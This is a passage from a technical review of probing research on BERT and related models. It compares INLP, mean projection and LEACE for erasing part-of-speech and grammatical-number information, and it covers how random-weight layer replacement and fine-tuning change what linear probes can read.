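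| Noun, other property +1 | (2, 1) | (1.5, 1.5) | (0, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Noun, other property −1 | (0, −1) | (−0.5, −0.5) | (0, 0) | (0, −1) |
| Verb, other property +1 | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Verb, other property −1 | (−2, −1) | (−1.5, −1.5) | (0, 0) | (0, −1) |

The best linear probe subtracts the second number from the first, which gives exactly +1 for nouns and −1 for verbs. Removing that direction leaves a mix of the two numbers, from which a new probe can still get three of the four words right. Removing the new probe's direction as well erases everything, including the other property. The average noun is (1, 0) and the average verb is (−1, 0). Removing the direction between these averages instead erases the tag and leaves the other property intact.

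*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) makes the same distinction for models that predict the next word. For a standard type of linear probe, the weights are

$$w = \Sigma_W^{-1}\Delta\mu,$$

where $\Delta\mu$ is the difference between the class averages and $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance within the classes. The probe therefore gives weight to numbers that only help it cancel noise. The direction that best reads a label can differ from the one that best changes the model's behaviour.

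*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) reran the BERT experiments with two more precise methods. For each label, mean projection removes the direction that runs from the average of that label's vectors to the average of all the others. LEACE provably removes all linearly readable information about the label while changing the vectors as little as possible. The table shows accuracy on unmasked words, which the intact BERT predicts correctly 94.1% of the time.

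| Method | 45 tags removed | Random directions | 12 tags removed | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 14.6% | 4.9% | 73.0% | 90.2% |
| Mean projection | 65.4% | 93.9% | 86.9% | 94.1% |
| LEACE | 71.0% | 94.0% | 90.2% | 94.0% |

With INLP and 45 tags, removing random directions did more damage than removing the targeted ones. INLP had to remove 765 directions this time, so almost nothing remained in either case. Elazar and colleagues had removed 585 and found the opposite, with accuracy at 12.3% after targeted removal and 56.5% after random removal. With the newer methods, only the removal of targeted directions had an effect.

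There is therefore still evidence that BERT uses the tag information, but the effect is much smaller than INLP suggested. Removing the 12 tags with LEACE lowers performance at masked positions by 6.5 points, compared with 23.7 in the original experiment.

This comparison still favours the targeted directions somewhat, because it matches the number of directions removed but not the size of the change. When mean projection removed the 45 tags at masked positions, the new vectors had an average cosine of 0.78 with the originals, compared with 0.97 after removing 45 random directions. A stricter control would remove unrelated directions that change the vectors just as much.

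Another check tested whether removing the tags had also destroyed other information that BERT needed. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues added the correct tags back to the unmasked words' vectors and retrained the output layer, which raised accuracy to 96.8%. Elazar and colleagues found that the same additions improve an intact BERT by 3 to 4 points, from 94.1% to roughly 97% or 98%. The 96.8% is close to that level, so removing the tags probably destroyed little else that BERT needed.

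### Singular and plural verbs

Verb agreement is a cleaner test because it depends on one known label. In "the boy that holds the keys [MASK] to the movies", BERT should give "goes" a higher probability than "go" because "boy" is singular. In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) used INLP to remove grammatical number from BERT-base's hidden states and concluded that BERT relies on a linear encoding of it to predict the verb's form. The information passes from the noun to the verb between layers 3 and 8, mostly through other words.

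BERT used separate sets of directions for the grammatical number of nouns and of verbs, but a single linear probe trained on both could read number almost perfectly. A successful probe can therefore make it look as if BERT uses one shared encoding when it uses two.

In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) used verb agreement in BERT to test the interventions themselves. They measured how completely each method changed the subject's grammatical number and how well it preserved the number of another noun. No method did both well at every layer. Methods that erase number were far less reliable than those that swap singular and plural. They judged the results with further probes, trained on separate sentences, so their measure can miss information that BERT uses but those probes don't detect.

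Recent work outside the BERT family also finds that probe directions can mislead. In an experiment on people's birth years in Llama-2-7B, *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) replaces the part of a hidden state along a chosen direction with the value from a prompt about someone else. If the model uses that direction, its predicted decade of birth should move towards the other person's. The paper finds that probes without a penalty on large weights favour features that fail such tests. *LIBERTy* (2026) applies LEACE to an encoder, DeBERTa-base, but only after fine-tuning, so it tests what a classifier trained on labels uses rather than what pre-training taught the network to use.

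### Replacing layers with random weights

Developers usually fine-tune BERT, so they may care more about which layers help with fine-tuning than about which ones BERT uses to predict words. In *Investigating Transferability in Pretrained Language Models*, Tamkin, Singh and colleagues (2020) kept BERT-base's word embeddings and first $k$ blocks, gave the remaining blocks random weights, and fine-tuned the whole network. They repeated this for every $k$ from 0 to 12 on SST-2, QNLI and CoLA (judging whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable). They fine-tuned on 500, 5,000 or 50,000 examples, except that CoLA was too small for the largest size.

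Linear probes on the averaged tokens were near chance in the first six layers on all three tasks, but keeping the pre-trained weights of those layers produced large gains after fine-tuning. With large fine-tuning sets, the later layers contributed less, despite their higher probe scores. Tamkin and colleagues conclude that layers with high probe scores are neither necessary nor sufficient for high accuracy. With only 500 examples, however, each layer's benefit followed its probe score much more closely, perhaps because the network had less opportunity to change.

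They also replaced or kept three consecutive blocks at a time, using 5,000 examples. On QNLI, almost all the benefit came from the first four blocks. On SST-2, losing the middle blocks hurt performance most, and on CoLA the effect was more evenly spread. Shuffling all 12 pre-trained blocks left BERT little better on average than a network with random blocks, so the blocks help mainly when combined in their original order.

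The near-chance probe scores on SST-2 are hard to believe. Averaged GloVe vectors reach 80% on similar data, and every trained layer clearly beat guessing in the IMDb experiment with 100 untrained copies. Tamkin and colleagues appear to have trained their probes with the same very low learning rate they used for fine-tuning, and they stopped early, so the probes may have been undertrained. The mismatch between readability and usefulness could therefore be smaller on sentiment than it looks.

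A probe tests the vectors a layer outputs, while fine-tuning starts from the layer's weights and can change those vectors. An early layer can therefore be a good starting point for learning sentiment even if its output does not yet separate positive from negative reviews.

### What changes once BERT sees the labels

Zhou and Srikumar (2021), in *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT*, measured separability in the strict sense. Their method groups the training vectors into clusters that each contain only one label and whose convex hulls (the smallest convex regions that enclose them) don't overlap. If each label needs only one cluster, a linear classifier can separate the labels. The table gives results for the last layer of BERT-base, with accuracies from non-linear probes.

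| Task | Labels | Clusters before fine-tuning | Clusters after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 17 | 17 | 17 | 93.4% | 95.7% |
| Grammatical relations | 46 | 46 | 46 | 89.4% | 94.8% |
| Function of a preposition | 40 | 40 | 40 | 87.8% | 89.6% |
| Type of question | 50 | 162 | 51 | 85.2% | 90.4% |

The third task is to distinguish, for example, the "at" that marks a time in "at noon" from the "at" that marks a place in "at school". Strict linear separation is weak evidence of real structure in this task because each pair of labels has so few examples. With 4,282 training examples and 40 labels, two labels have about 214 examples between them on average, few enough to be separable even if the labels were assigned arbitrarily. Two part-of-speech tags have about 1,980 on average, which by Cover's theorem is too many to be separable under arbitrary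 labels. Separation of the tags is therefore better evidence of real structure, although Zhou and Srikumar did not run the test on an untrained BERT.

Fine-tuning changed the vectors even when the labels were already separable. Training on preposition functions moved all 40 labels further from their nearest neighbours. Training on parts of speech, which puts all prepositions under one tag, moved all 40 closer together and lowered accuracy on preposition functions from 87.8% to 83.2%. Fine-tuning largely preserved the overall arrangement of the labels. On the four tasks with separable labels, the distances between labels before and after training correlated above 0.5, even in the upper layers.

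A higher probe score after fine-tuning doesn't necessarily mean that BERT has learned something new. In *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Sentence-level Probing for Linguistic Knowledge*, Mosbach, Khokhlova and colleagues (2020) used linear probes to detect sentences in which two neighbouring words had been swapped. Fine-tuning BERT on CoLA raised probe accuracy in layers 7 to 12 by an average of 4.7 points for the CLS token, but by only 1.5 for averaged tokens. The improved CLS scores were not significantly better than those from averaging BERT's tokens before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning had apparently moved information into the CLS token from elsewhere in BERT. In RoBERTa, the CLS token also spread its attention over more words in the last three layers after fine-tuning on CoLA.

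Fine-tuning on sentiment had the opposite effect, lowering accuracy on swapped words by 4.6 points with the CLS token and 3.2 with averaged tokens. Mehrafarin, Rajaee and Pilehvar (2022), in *On the Importance of Data Size in Probing Fine-tuned Models*, found that such losses depend heavily on the amount of fine-tuning. When they fine-tuned BERT to recognise questions with the same meaning, using the 364,000 question pairs in QQP, accuracy on swapped words at layer 12 fell from 83.2% to 54.1%, barely above chance. With 7,000 pairs, it fell only to 77.5%. The number of training steps caused most of this difference, since the two versions scored within 0.1 points of each other when trained for the same number of steps.

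The BERT trained on all the question pairs judged 90.6% of new pairs correctly, compared with 82.4% for the one trained on 7,000. As it got better at the task, word order became much harder to read from its last layer. A low probe score can be more informative about what BERT uses than a high one, because a linear classifier on that layer cannot use information that no linear probe can find there.
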